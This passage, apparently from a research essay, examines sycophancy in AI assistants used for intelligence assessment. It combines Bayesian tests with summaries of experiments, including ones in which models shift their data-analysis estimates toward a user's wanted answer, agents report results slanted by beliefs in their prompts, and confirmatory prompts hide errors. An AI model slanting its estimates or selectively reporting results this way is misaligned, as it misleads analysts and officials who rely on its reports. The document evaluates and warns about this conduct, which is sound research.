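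Models that resist users may also resist better sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual multiple-choice questions and a suggested answer that differed from the model's own. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 27 per cent when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. In half of the questions the suggestion was right and the model had been wrong, so Opus 5 rejected useful corrections as well as bad advice. An agency that bought a model only because it was the least sycophantic might get one that gives too little weight to the agency's best source. Models may behave differently on secret matters, though, because they have less knowledge of their own about them.

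### Unequal costs of error

Another argument for leaning toward an agency's warnings is that missing an attack can cost far more than a false alarm. This is a good reason to act on a low probability. Let *M* be the cost of being unprepared for a real attack and *F* the cost of a needless alert. If *p* is the probability of an attack, an official should raise the alert when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

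*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold for issuing an alert is a 10 per cent chance of attack. How bad each error is affects the threshold but not the likelihood of an attack. The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes a related distinction in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). Having a plane to catch may settle the practical question of whether to spend more time examining an argument, but how confident to be in the conclusion normally depends on the evidence.

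Officials use the same probability for several decisions, so an analyst who rounds it up to make sure they take the danger seriously could lead them to make the wrong choice on another. Suppose they are also considering a first strike, and that striking when no attack was coming would be twice as bad as waiting when one was. They should then strike only if the probability of an attack is above 67 per cent. If the analyst's actual estimate is 54 per cent, they should raise the alert but not strike. If the analyst reports 73 per cent to be safe, the same reasoning would lead them to strike.

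### A test for sycophancy

Multiplying the odds of an attack by a report's likelihood ratio separates what the agency already believed from what the report adds. This suggests testing whether an assistant gives a new report the same likelihood ratio whatever the agency's view, which may change only the starting odds. In the example, the agency's 70 per cent is odds of 7 to 3, and the report's likelihood ratio of 1/2 lowers them to 7 to 6, or about 54 per cent. If the agency had started at 30 per cent, the same report should also halve the odds, lowering the probability to about 18 per cent.

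A tester could therefore show the assistant the same report several times, changing only the agency's stated estimate, and work out the ratio from the answers. An assistant that goes from 70 to 68 per cent has used a ratio of about 0.9, which treats the report as almost no evidence. If it uses 1/2 when nobody mentions the agency's view, that view has changed how it reads the report.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on chatbots. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before and after seeing some evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They then used its other answers to calculate what its updated estimate should have been. The method does not require knowing the true answer, which makes it attractive for intelligence analysis.

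They also compared the models' answers when the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. Some movement toward a third party's opinion is reasonable, but moving further when the user holds that opinion looks like sycophancy. All six models in the main results did this. The extra movement was equivalent to raising the odds by about 7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than tripling them for the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.2. The models are small or ageing, and the tasks were predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or socially acceptable. An agency could adapt the comparison by attributing an estimate first to an allied service with equal access and an equal record, and then to itself.

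A correct final figure would not show that an assistant had avoided sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues found that when a model reacted too weakly to evidence, user pressure often moved it closer to the answer it should have given. The model was then right by luck, and the same pressure would mislead it on another question.

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models, and all of them deferred more when the user assigned a task than when the user was discussing a claim, even though the study kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation but 19 on tasks, meaning its answers moved about a fifth as far as the user's apparent opinion did. An agency should therefore run the test inside a realistic task, such as drafting a key judgement, as well as by asking for a number.

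### Counting the agency's view twice

An assistant can pass this test and still mislead an analyst. Suppose the analyst has read the agency's paper and asks the assistant for its opinion before the new report arrives. The assistant has retrieved the same paper and answers that an attack is 70 per cent likely. The assistant is justified in deferring to the paper, but the analyst mistakes its answer for an independent assessment.

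An independent assessor who started from even odds and reached 70 per cent must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. So the analyst multiplies the agency's odds by 7/3 again. When the new report arrives, the analyst reads it correctly.

| | Agency's view counted once | Agency's view counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the report | 7/3 | 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9 |
| Probability before the report | 70% | 84% |
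| Odds after the report | 7/6 | 49/18 |
| Probability after the report | 54% | 73% |

The analyst accepts evidence against an attack yet ends up more worried than the agency was at the start. Batista and Griffiths trace the harm from selected evidence to a similar mistake, because the users they describe also treat a chatbot's output as independent.

According to Goldman, a second person's agreement supports the first person's view only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in either case a "non-discriminating reflector". If an assistant repeats the agency's view 90 per cent of the time whether the agency is right or wrong, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and its agreement should not change the analyst's confidence in that view.

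An assistant can read the agency's paper and still do better than this. Goldman allows that someone can study another person's reasons, look for flaws and then agree on good grounds. Suppose the agency has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and an assistant that checks its reasoning agrees 90 per cent of the time when the agency is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. The assistant's agreement raises the chance that the agency is right to about 78 per cent. Its disagreement changes the figure more, lowering it to about 37 per cent.

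In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about opinions that depend on each other does not always hold. One possible exception is a follower who chose the leader carefully, because that choice is evidence that the leader is reliable. This exception does not seem to apply to the assistant, which follows the agency because the agency set it up that way.

Agencies should expect AI assistants to repeat their assessments often. Shapira and colleagues found that a wrong answer was particularly persuasive when it appeared to come from a lookup tool, which is much like the way a model would receive a retrieved assessment. A simple remedy is for the assistant to state where its starting figure came from, for example "The 70 per cent figure is from the agency's paper, and I have no separate evidence", so that the analyst doesn't count the same evidence twice.

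### The objection from background beliefs

The test assumes that a report has one correct likelihood ratio, whatever the reader already believes. The strongest objection is that background beliefs can rightly affect how someone reads a report.

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side became more convinced of its original view. Psychologists call this belief polarisation, and many took it as clear evidence of irrationality.

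*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is better.

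In intelligence, the extra fact is often whether a source is honest. Suppose an agency asks an officer in the neighbour's army whether an attack is planned. If he is honest, he denies it 20 per cent of the time when an attack is coming and 80 per cent of the time when none is. If his own security service controls him, he denies it 90 per cent of the time when an attack is coming, to put the agency off its guard, and 50 per cent of the time when none is. The table shows where an analyst who starts at 70 per cent should end up.

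| Chance that the source is controlled | After he denies an attack | After he warns of one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 88% |
| 90% | 79% | 46% |

If an agency has good evidence that the officer is controlled, it should become more worried when he denies an attack. An assistant that adopted the agency's doubts about him would raise its likelihood ratio for the denial from about 0.35 to about 1.6. It would then fail the simple test, although it had done nothing wrong.

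### What survives of the test

The likelihood ratios in the table depend on the agency's doubts about the officer, not on the 70 per cent estimate. An analyst who started at 30 per cent and had the same doubts should use the same ratios. So the test works if the tester changes only the agency's estimate of the threat and holds fixed any beliefs about the source, such as these doubts.

In each row of the table, one answer raises the probability and the other lowers it. An agency should not treat the officer's denials as deception and his warnings as honest, because its estimate would then rise whatever he said, to 79 or 88 per cent. The "cover story" theory of Iraq's tubes had much the same fault. If the assistant discounts a source, it must do so whether the source reports a threat or denies one.

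The doubts also need their own evidence. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models a community whose members trust evidence less the more its source disagrees with them. When trust falls steeply enough with disagreement, the community splits into lasting camps that no longer influence each other. An agency that graded its sources by whether they shared its opinion could cut itself off in the same way. A surprising report is some reason to suspect its source, but a properly calculated likelihood ratio already allows for that, so marking the report down again for disagreeing would count the suspicion twice.

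Kelly also distinguishes dismissing contrary evidence from examining it closely. It is unreasonable to reject a report simply because it conflicts with one's belief, because someone who did this after consulting two equally reliable experts who disagreed would believe whichever one spoke first. But it is legitimate to examine an unwelcome report more closely and find a real flaw in it, such as a photograph with the wrong date, since the flaw exists regardless of who finds it.

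However, people who examine only unwelcome reports will find flaws only in those. Kelly concludes that anyone who knows they do this should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it. Limited time partly excuses people, but an assistant can check welcome reports just as closely in little extra time, so an agency has less reason to accept uneven scrutiny from it than from a person.

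Some bias shows up only over many cases. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational to polarise in a predictable direction, whatever one's background beliefs. A rational reasoner may become more confident after reading a particular report but cannot expect this in advance. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this principle into a measurement by testing, across many questions, whether a model's starting estimate predicts which way it will move after further reasoning. It often did, with high estimates tending to rise and low ones to fall, and on questions with known answers this pattern was associated with lower accuracy.

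An agency could run the same check on its assistant without waiting to learn which threats were real. It would have to interpret the result carefully, because overcautious starting estimates can produce the same pattern. If a model's estimate is 70 per cent when it should be 90, good evidence will tend to raise it.

Lasting disagreement between an agency and an outside critic is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes that two ideally rational people may never agree, even with an endless stream of shared evidence. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) finds that beliefs on several separate issues can all stay polarised under rational updating, though some more demanding patterns involving combinations of issues cannot last.

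### Three cases

In all three cases, the agency puts the probability of an attack at 70 per cent, and a new satellite report shows some of the neighbour's units returning to barracks. Taken at face value, the report is half as likely if an attack is coming as it is if no attack is coming.

One assistant writes that it starts from the agency's estimate of 70 per cent because the agency has sources the assistant cannot see. After confirming that the agency had not already used the satellite report, it lowers the estimate to 54 per cent. The assistant is clearly deferring to the agency, and this would still be reasonable if the attack never came, since Shapira and colleagues sensibly judge a change of mind by the support available at the time.

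Another assistant gives the report a ratio of 1/2 when it isn't told the agency's view. When its instructions mention the agency's 70 per cent estimate, it calls the withdrawal "consistent with either outcome" and leaves the estimate unchanged. The instructions gave it no new information about the satellite, the units or the neighbour's habits. This is clear sycophancy, even though every sentence it wrote might pass a fact check.

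The third assistant finds an old agency paper in which analysts claimed that the neighbour once staged a withdrawal before an attack. It concludes that the current withdrawal may be staged too, gives the report a ratio of 0.9 and lowers the estimate only to 68 per cent. The paper is directly relevant to interpreting the report, so the assistant has the kind of reason that Jern and colleagues allow. But there is only one precedent, and the analysts who called it staged may already have believed that the neighbour was hostile. That belief could raise both the starting estimate and the suspicion of a trick, so the two are hard to separate.

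Dorst's argument makes this case even harder. He rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. An old paper about one possible trick seems ambiguous in this sense. The analyst can still ask the assistant what a genuine withdrawal would look like. If the assistant can name signs, such as units unloading their ammunition, someone can check for them. If it would call any withdrawal a trick, it is protecting the agency's view from evidence. Until someone has checked, the draft should give both figures and the assumption that separates them. The figure is 54 per cent if the withdrawal is genuine evidence of restraint and 68 per cent if the old precedent deserves that much weight.

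## Whether models change their conclusions to suit the wanted answer

An analyst who asks an assistant to "show that" a rival is preparing sabotage reveals the wanted answer without stating a belief or supplying evidence. The optimists' case depends on models reaching the same conclusion whatever the user hopes for, which pessimists don't expect. The argument for relying on an agency's assessment doesn't justify changing the conclusion here, because that assessment may rest on secret sources, while the user's wish is not evidence about the threat.

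Ryan Allen and Aticus Peterson, who study business strategy, introduced the term "goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy" in *Intelligence Without Integrity*. It describes cases where cues about the desired result change a model's analytical conclusions, even though the evidence stays the same and the user states no belief. In the taxonomy of Ye and colleagues, it is closest to the subtle favouring of a user's interpretation.

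Many tests of sycophancy instead have a user dispute an answer the model has already given. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models this way on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58 per cent of cases, ending with a correct answer in 44 per cent of all cases and a wrong one in 15 per cent. The user in such a test can see the answer change, but a goal cue comes before the model answers, so the user sees only the answer that the cue helped to produce.

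### The hospital-merger experiment

Allen and Peterson wrote a program that generated five years of price records for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. They chose the effect of the mergers, so they knew the right answer. The mergers raised prices by about 8 per cent in cardiology, 10 per cent in maternity and 7 per cent in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The rises took months to build up, and the program added seasonal swings, random shocks and missing records that partly hid them.

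By the end of the period, the mergers had raised prices by an average of 4.17 per cent across all six departments. A simpler but defensible analysis, which includes the early months when prices had hardly moved, gives about 2 per cent.

Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data, writing and running their own code. In the neutral request, the user asked them to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two requests, the user wrote "I want to show" that they do, or that they do not. Allen and Peterson ran each model with each request 30 times, or 15 for Google's models, which cost far more to run. They then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions after clues to the model and the request had been removed from the text. Its coding closely matched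 a research assistant's on a sample of 46.

To measure how far a model gave way, they compared its average estimate for a department under the neutral request, *N*, with its average when the user wanted to show no rise, *P*:

Compliance = (*N* − *P*) / (*N* + ε)

Here ε is one millionth and only prevents division by zero. If a model estimated a rise of 8 per cent in cardiology under the neutral request, and 2 per cent when the user wanted no rise, it would score 6/8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the estimate did not change, and 1 means the whole rise disappeared. Allen and Peterson average the scores over the six departments and reverse the sign to get what they call the model's integrity.

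Asking the better-performing models to show a rise generally increased their estimates, and asking them to show no rise reduced them. The reduction was strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson plot the shift for each model but do not print the figures, so its direction is clearer than its exact size. The same pattern appeared in the data about shops.

The requests also affected the models' methods. Models used fixed effects, a standard way of removing lasting differences between hospitals, most often when the request was neutral. Very few models noticed that the rises built up slowly, and most that did were leading models whose user wanted to show a rise. The goal cue may have pushed the model toward a better analysis in those runs, but only by luck, since a user who wanted the opposite result would have pushed it away from one.

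Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model told "I want to show" could present its findings charitably and still keep its estimates fixed. They are replying to the objection that the phrase is a fairly explicit instruction, and that a lawyer who received it would make the best case for the client without being accused of faulty reasoning. I don't think the instruction excuses changing the estimates, because a user who receives an estimate of 1 per cent has no way of knowing that a neutral request would have produced 4 per cent.

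### Whether more capable models resist better

The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often shifted the most when the user wanted no rise. Newer models also tended to be more accurate and less stable. An agency that buys the model with the best test scores may therefore get one that is more likely to shift toward the answer the user wants.

More capable models could plausibly be either more or less likely to change their conclusions to suit the user. A model that can analyse the data in many ways can choose the one that gives the wanted answer. It may also be better at inferring what the user hopes to hear, and training on human ratings may have rewarded it for acting on that inference. On the other hand, accurate analysis depends on ignoring irrelevant information, including the user's wishes, and a model that analyses the evidence better should be harder to sway. Developers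 also put much effort into training their leading models to resist manipulation.

The results favour the first argument, but less strongly than they seem to, because the compliance formula tends to exaggerate shifts in small estimates. Suppose a weak model wrongly estimates a rise of 15 per cent and lowers it to 12 when the user wants no rise, while an accurate model goes from 4 per cent to 1. Both move by three points, but the weak model scores 0.2 and the accurate one 0.75. In the three departments with no real effect, an accurate neutral estimate is close to zero, so a fall from 0.2 per cent to zero counts as complete compliance.

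The formula also leaves out the request to show a rise. Allen and Peterson's second measure, a score out of nine for methods and results, covers all three requests, and the best models' scores fell the most on it too. But a score that starts low has little room to fall. The experiment is therefore good evidence that leading models shifted, and weaker evidence that they shifted because they were more capable.

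The experiment is also dated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on them. Xiao and Yu's later test suggests that ability alone doesn't determine whether a model is swayed, since a user's wrong hypothesis greatly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5's.

### Requests that models refuse and requests that they accept

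Some models resist even blunt pressure. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) studied two coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs to complete a task. P-hacking is trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a test in which two AI agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, under increasing pressure to find one. Both agents kept their estimates stable even when the user asked outright for significant results, which they refused to produce because they considered it scientific misconduct. They complied when the prompt described searching through alternative analyses for such results as a way to report uncertainty. Their estimates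 then grew most in the studies whose designs left the most analytical choices open.

This result conflicts with the hospital experiment, in which a milder request was enough to change the estimate. The difference may be because asking for "significant results" resembles the misconduct that models learn to refuse, while "I want to show" resembles ordinary work. The data also differed, because the hospital records contained a real effect that a competent analyst could put at 2 or 4 per cent. A model could therefore lower its estimate without doing anything that looked improper.

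Intelligence agencies have a legitimate reason to make requests like the one that worked. An official deciding whether to send patrol boats may well ask for the most dangerous interpretation the reports allow, and an assistant would be right to look for it. But readers may later mistake the worst case for the best estimate. The Butler Review warned of this mistake in British assessments of Iraq, and assistants that can produce a persuasive worst case in minutes could make it more common.

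### Wrong conclusions and slanted tone

A model may also keep its conclusion and change only the tone, which can mislead a busy reader nearly as much. Balani and Panda tried to measure changes in conclusion and tone separately. They wrote summaries of four sets of results and gave each to a model with four different instructions, 30 times per combination, for 480 responses.

The first summary described a real effect. In the second, the length of the texts under study explained an apparent effect. The third described a study large enough to give good evidence of no effect, and the fourth described a study too small to show whether there was an effect. The instructions asked for a balanced description, an honest assessment, relentless criticism or the strongest case that the findings mattered. An AI judge then compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often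 the judge found the conclusion wrong.

| What the results supported | Balanced | Honest | Critical | Strongest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Good evidence of no effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Tone changed more often than conclusions did. The critical instruction slanted the tone of at least 83 per cent of responses, whatever the results supported. When there was good evidence of no effect, asking for the strongest case slanted the tone of 90 per cent of responses but produced no wrong conclusions.

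The user wanted a positive finding, but most of the responses behind the 100 per cent figure didn't give one. They wrongly called the study credible evidence of no effect, when it was too small to show that. The instruction apparently caused this error, but the error wasn't sycophancy in the usual sense, because it didn't give the user the wanted answer.

The 97 per cent figure is closer to what an agency should worry about. Without denying the numbers, the model found reasons to distrust a genuine effect, such as the sample size and results that looked too uniform. However, it had been told to focus exclusively on weaknesses, so it was partly just following instructions. The user would know that the answer was one-sided, but a colleague who later read it without the instruction might not.

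Balani and Panda also do not name the model they tested. In the two most extreme cells, their AI judge marked nearly every response as both reaching a wrong conclusion and changing only in tone, although their definitions make these incompatible. The experiment therefore separates fact from tone least reliably where the reported effects are largest.

The row of zeros is more informative. Those results had failed an explicit check, and the model did not call the effect real even when asked for the strongest case. The critical instruction did not test this, since it pushed toward the right answer. Together with the coding agents' behaviour, this suggests that pressure has the most effect where the evidence leaves room for interpretation. In the cable case, an assistant might handle a report from a known fabricator correctly whatever the user wanted, but still slant its reading of an unconfirmed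 rumour about the navy's plans.

### Beliefs in the prompt

An agency is more likely to tell an assistant its beliefs than to demand a particular answer. Two experiments in mid-2026 tested the effect of a stated belief. Both used the same survey data and the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, but their results differed.

Human researchers had already disagreed about these data along political lines. Teams with pro-immigration views tended to find that immigration increased support, while teams with anti-immigration views tended to find that it reduced support. For each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

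Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent one of these two beliefs in a short paragraph of its system prompt. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried ten statistical analyses in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 points, about 72 per cent of the human gap.

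When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship, a smaller gap of 0.8 points remained. The belief could therefore produce a difference on its own. The agents also made their results look more certain than the human teams had. Relative to the estimates' standard errors, which measure their uncertainty, the gap between the two sides was nearly nine times as large as among humans. Similar divisions appeared with GPT-5.4, and with Claude on questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

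The agents' logs show that the two groups' results were almost identical in the first round. The gap opened as the agents decided what to try next, and widened when each chose a result to report. Two agents, for example, found much the same negative relationship. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding, while the one with the pro-immigration belief wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned further controls. Those controls were reasonable, but the first agent had just as much reason to add them. Kelly describes the same habit in people.

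Reviewers rarely noticed anything wrong. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports across the four questions. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and most of the experts assigned to a report passed it in 31 cases, though they often disagreed with one another. A manager checking one intelligence draft for weak sourcing would have similar difficulty, because the draft doesn't show which other analyses the assistant tried and dropped.

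Researchers can detect some of this from logs. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so Miao and colleagues could pool thousands of analyses and calculate how unusual any reported result was among them. They found that 13.5 per cent of the human teams' results fell in the most extreme 5 per cent. The teams were therefore hardly a neutral benchmark, although the comparison depends on which analyses the agents tried.

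Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no detectable effect of a stated belief on agents' conclusions. Their prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. They ran Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, 20 times each with this description and 20 times without it. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely moved. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five runs with the description and two without it, and Codex in four and three. Chance could easily produce these differences.

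Several features of the experiments could explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. That belief also matched the direction of most estimates, since 71 per cent of the analyses that Miao and colleagues pooled gave a negative one. Miao and colleagues made each agent search for ten rounds and commit to one result, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, which could hide selective reporting. The models differed too, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Testing both designs on the same models would help separate these explanations.

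### The step from evidence to verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also directly instructed the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex supported it in five, up from three.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. In many neutral runs, it had stated in advance what would count as support, such as negative and significant results on at least four of six survey questions. Under the new instruction, 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit rule, up from nine, and at least ten of those 12 runs found support. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because the counts also imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule found support, compared with none of 11 before.

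The gap between estimates and verdicts matters for intelligence because officials read the verdict first. Two drafts about the survey ships could list the same photographs, radio call and rumour and weigh them the same way, yet one could call sabotage "likely" and the other "unlikely". ICD 203 fixes the range of probabilities for each word, but it can't specify how much evidence about ships justifies using that word. A reviewer who checked only whether the assistant had represented each report accurately would approve both drafts.

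Prompting an assistant to confirm findings can improve its test results when the findings are reproducible. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 published papers. According to *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post summarising the results, a confirmatory prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62 to 74 per cent. It also lowered Codex's detection rate for irreproducible findings from 90 to 60 per cent.

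With those figures, the prompt would improve overall accuracy whenever more than about 71 per cent of the findings were sound. Suppose an agency tests an assistant on its past judgements, 80 per cent of which were right. A similar prompt would raise the assistant's overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points, but the assistant would miss 40 per cent of the agency's mistakes instead of 10 per cent. An agency with a good record could therefore easily choose the version that misses more of its mistakes if it went by overall accuracy.

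### From a researcher's belief to an agency's mission

None of these experiments gave a model a fixed set of intelligence reports and varied what the agency believed about the threat. The experiment by Miao and colleagues comes closest, since it changed only a belief in the system prompt, but the belief was an imaginary researcher's. An agency's assistant may receive a mission statement, a list of priorities and years of old assessments. These could have more influence than one paragraph about immigration, and some of that influence would be justified.

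Research on roles, such as Asaad and colleagues' financial experiment, gives some reason to expect an effect. In settings where models act step by step, *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) compared assigned personas with the story surrounding a task and found that the story could override the persona. If this holds for analysis, telling an assistant to be an impartial analyst may help little when the rest of its prompt describes the work as a hunt for saboteurs.

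The direction of these findings is more likely to carry over to intelligence than their size. Like a statistician, an assistant drafting an assessment makes many small choices before anyone sees the result, such as whether to mention the broken winch and which past incident is a fair comparison. Intelligence questions may leave even more room for interpretation than survey data. But an assistant summarising 30 reports usually doesn't run a hundred analyses and choose one, so it might have fewer chances to move toward the wanted answer. The 72 per cent figure describes one model's answers to one question about immigration and can't be used as an estimate for threat assessments.

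Some differences between drafts would be harmless even in a perfect experiment. An assistant assigned to watch for sabotage can reasonably spend more of a draft on it, but the assignment gives it no reason to think these ships are more likely to be preparing an attack on the cables.

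## Whether agreeable assistants mislead the people who use them

A slanted answer damages an assessment only if the analyst accepts it. Pessimists expect analysts to do so, particularly when the answer supports what they already think. A reasonable reply is that analysts question sources for a living, so they should notice when an assistant plays down evidence against their view. Most of the relevant experiments tested members of the public and had nothing to do with intelligence work, so their results may not apply to analysts.

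### A hidden rule and five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument about selected evidence on 557 people from an online recruitment site. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants typed a guess and rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. Participants were in five groups, and the chatbot's instructions differed for each.

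| What the chatbot's instructions asked for | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the user guessed | 29.5% |
| Sequences that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic praise for the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| Sequences that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Nothing beyond running the task | 5.9% |

Participants with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. This feels like a successful test, but the sequence fits both the guess and the true rule, so it can't distinguish between them. A random sequence such as 14-6-40 fits the true rule but not the guess, so it rules the guess out at once.

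This may also explain why contradiction helped only about half as many people as random numbers did. The study's example of a contradicting sequence is 2-8-14, which rules out steps of two but could lead people to another wrong guess, that the numbers go up in equal steps.

The effects on confidence were larger. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the ordinary one. It fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting chatbot and by 56.8 with random numbers. People who used the confirming chatbot and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

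Most people in the group whose confidence fell by 57 points were wrong, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. An analyst in the same position could report low confidence, and an official would know to be careful. The ordinary chatbot left people wrong and slightly surer of themselves, which is more dangerous in a threat assessment.

The gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots, 8.4 against 14.1 per cent, could easily be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random-numbers group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. If the people who quit were the ones who were stuck, the random-numbers group would look more successful than it was. But this can't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of that group had quit and none of them would have found the rule, about 24 per cent of the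 whole group would have found it, four times the rate for the ordinary chatbot.

The bigger doubt is whether the result applies to analysts. The participants were lay people paid $1.10 to spend about five minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake. Analysts have more time, care more about the answer and can open the files themselves. But Batista and Griffiths knew the true rule and could draw random examples from it. An agency could at best draw a random sample of its raw reports, which would still reflect what its collectors chose to gather.

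### Agreement, conviction and trust

Few people mind being wrong about a number rule, but an analyst may have defended a judgement for years. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied something people do care about, whether they behaved well in a quarrel.

Three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or critical chatbot for eight turns.

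Endorsement raised people's ratings of how right they were, compared with criticism, by 62 and 43 per cent in the two experiments with imagined quarrels and by 25 per cent in the one with real quarrels. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right. Yet in all three experiments, people rated the endorsing replies as better and were more willing to return to their source. In the live chats, they also trusted the agreeable chatbot more. If analysts reacted the same way, an agency that chose its assistant by user satisfaction would tend to choose an agreeable one.

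The second experiment is the most relevant to professional sceptics. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the AI less and rated its advice as worse, but its endorsement changed their judgement about as much as a person's did. Their distrust of machines gave them no detectable protection. An analyst who sincerely claims never to take the assistant's word may still become more certain when it agrees with them.

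Endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which is worrying for an agency that introduces its assistant as a neutral check on human bias. However, participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had persuaded them.

The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An assistant makes a similar omission when it drafts a passage about survey ships without mentioning seabed science as a possible explanation, and the analyst then has to remember it unprompted.

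Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences they report therefore combine the effects of endorsement and criticism, and endorsement alone may have a smaller effect. People also want to think well of themselves after a quarrel. Some analysts may feel the same way about a judgement they have published, but a new analyst with no stake in the survey ships probably would not.

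### Accepting answers without checking them

An assistant that follows the agency's assumptions may contradict the analyst, and flattery can't explain why the analyst would then accept its answer. People may accept it because it is quick and fluent and saves them effort. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where people hand over a single task and keep control of the rest.

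In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They chose to consult it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors.

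Relying on such a chatbot can still be sensible. On those figures, it would improve people's overall accuracy if it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. This assumes that people would rely on it equally however accurate it was. But as with the confirmatory prompt for Codex, average accuracy could rise even as people made more mistakes on the questions where the agency's assumption was wrong.

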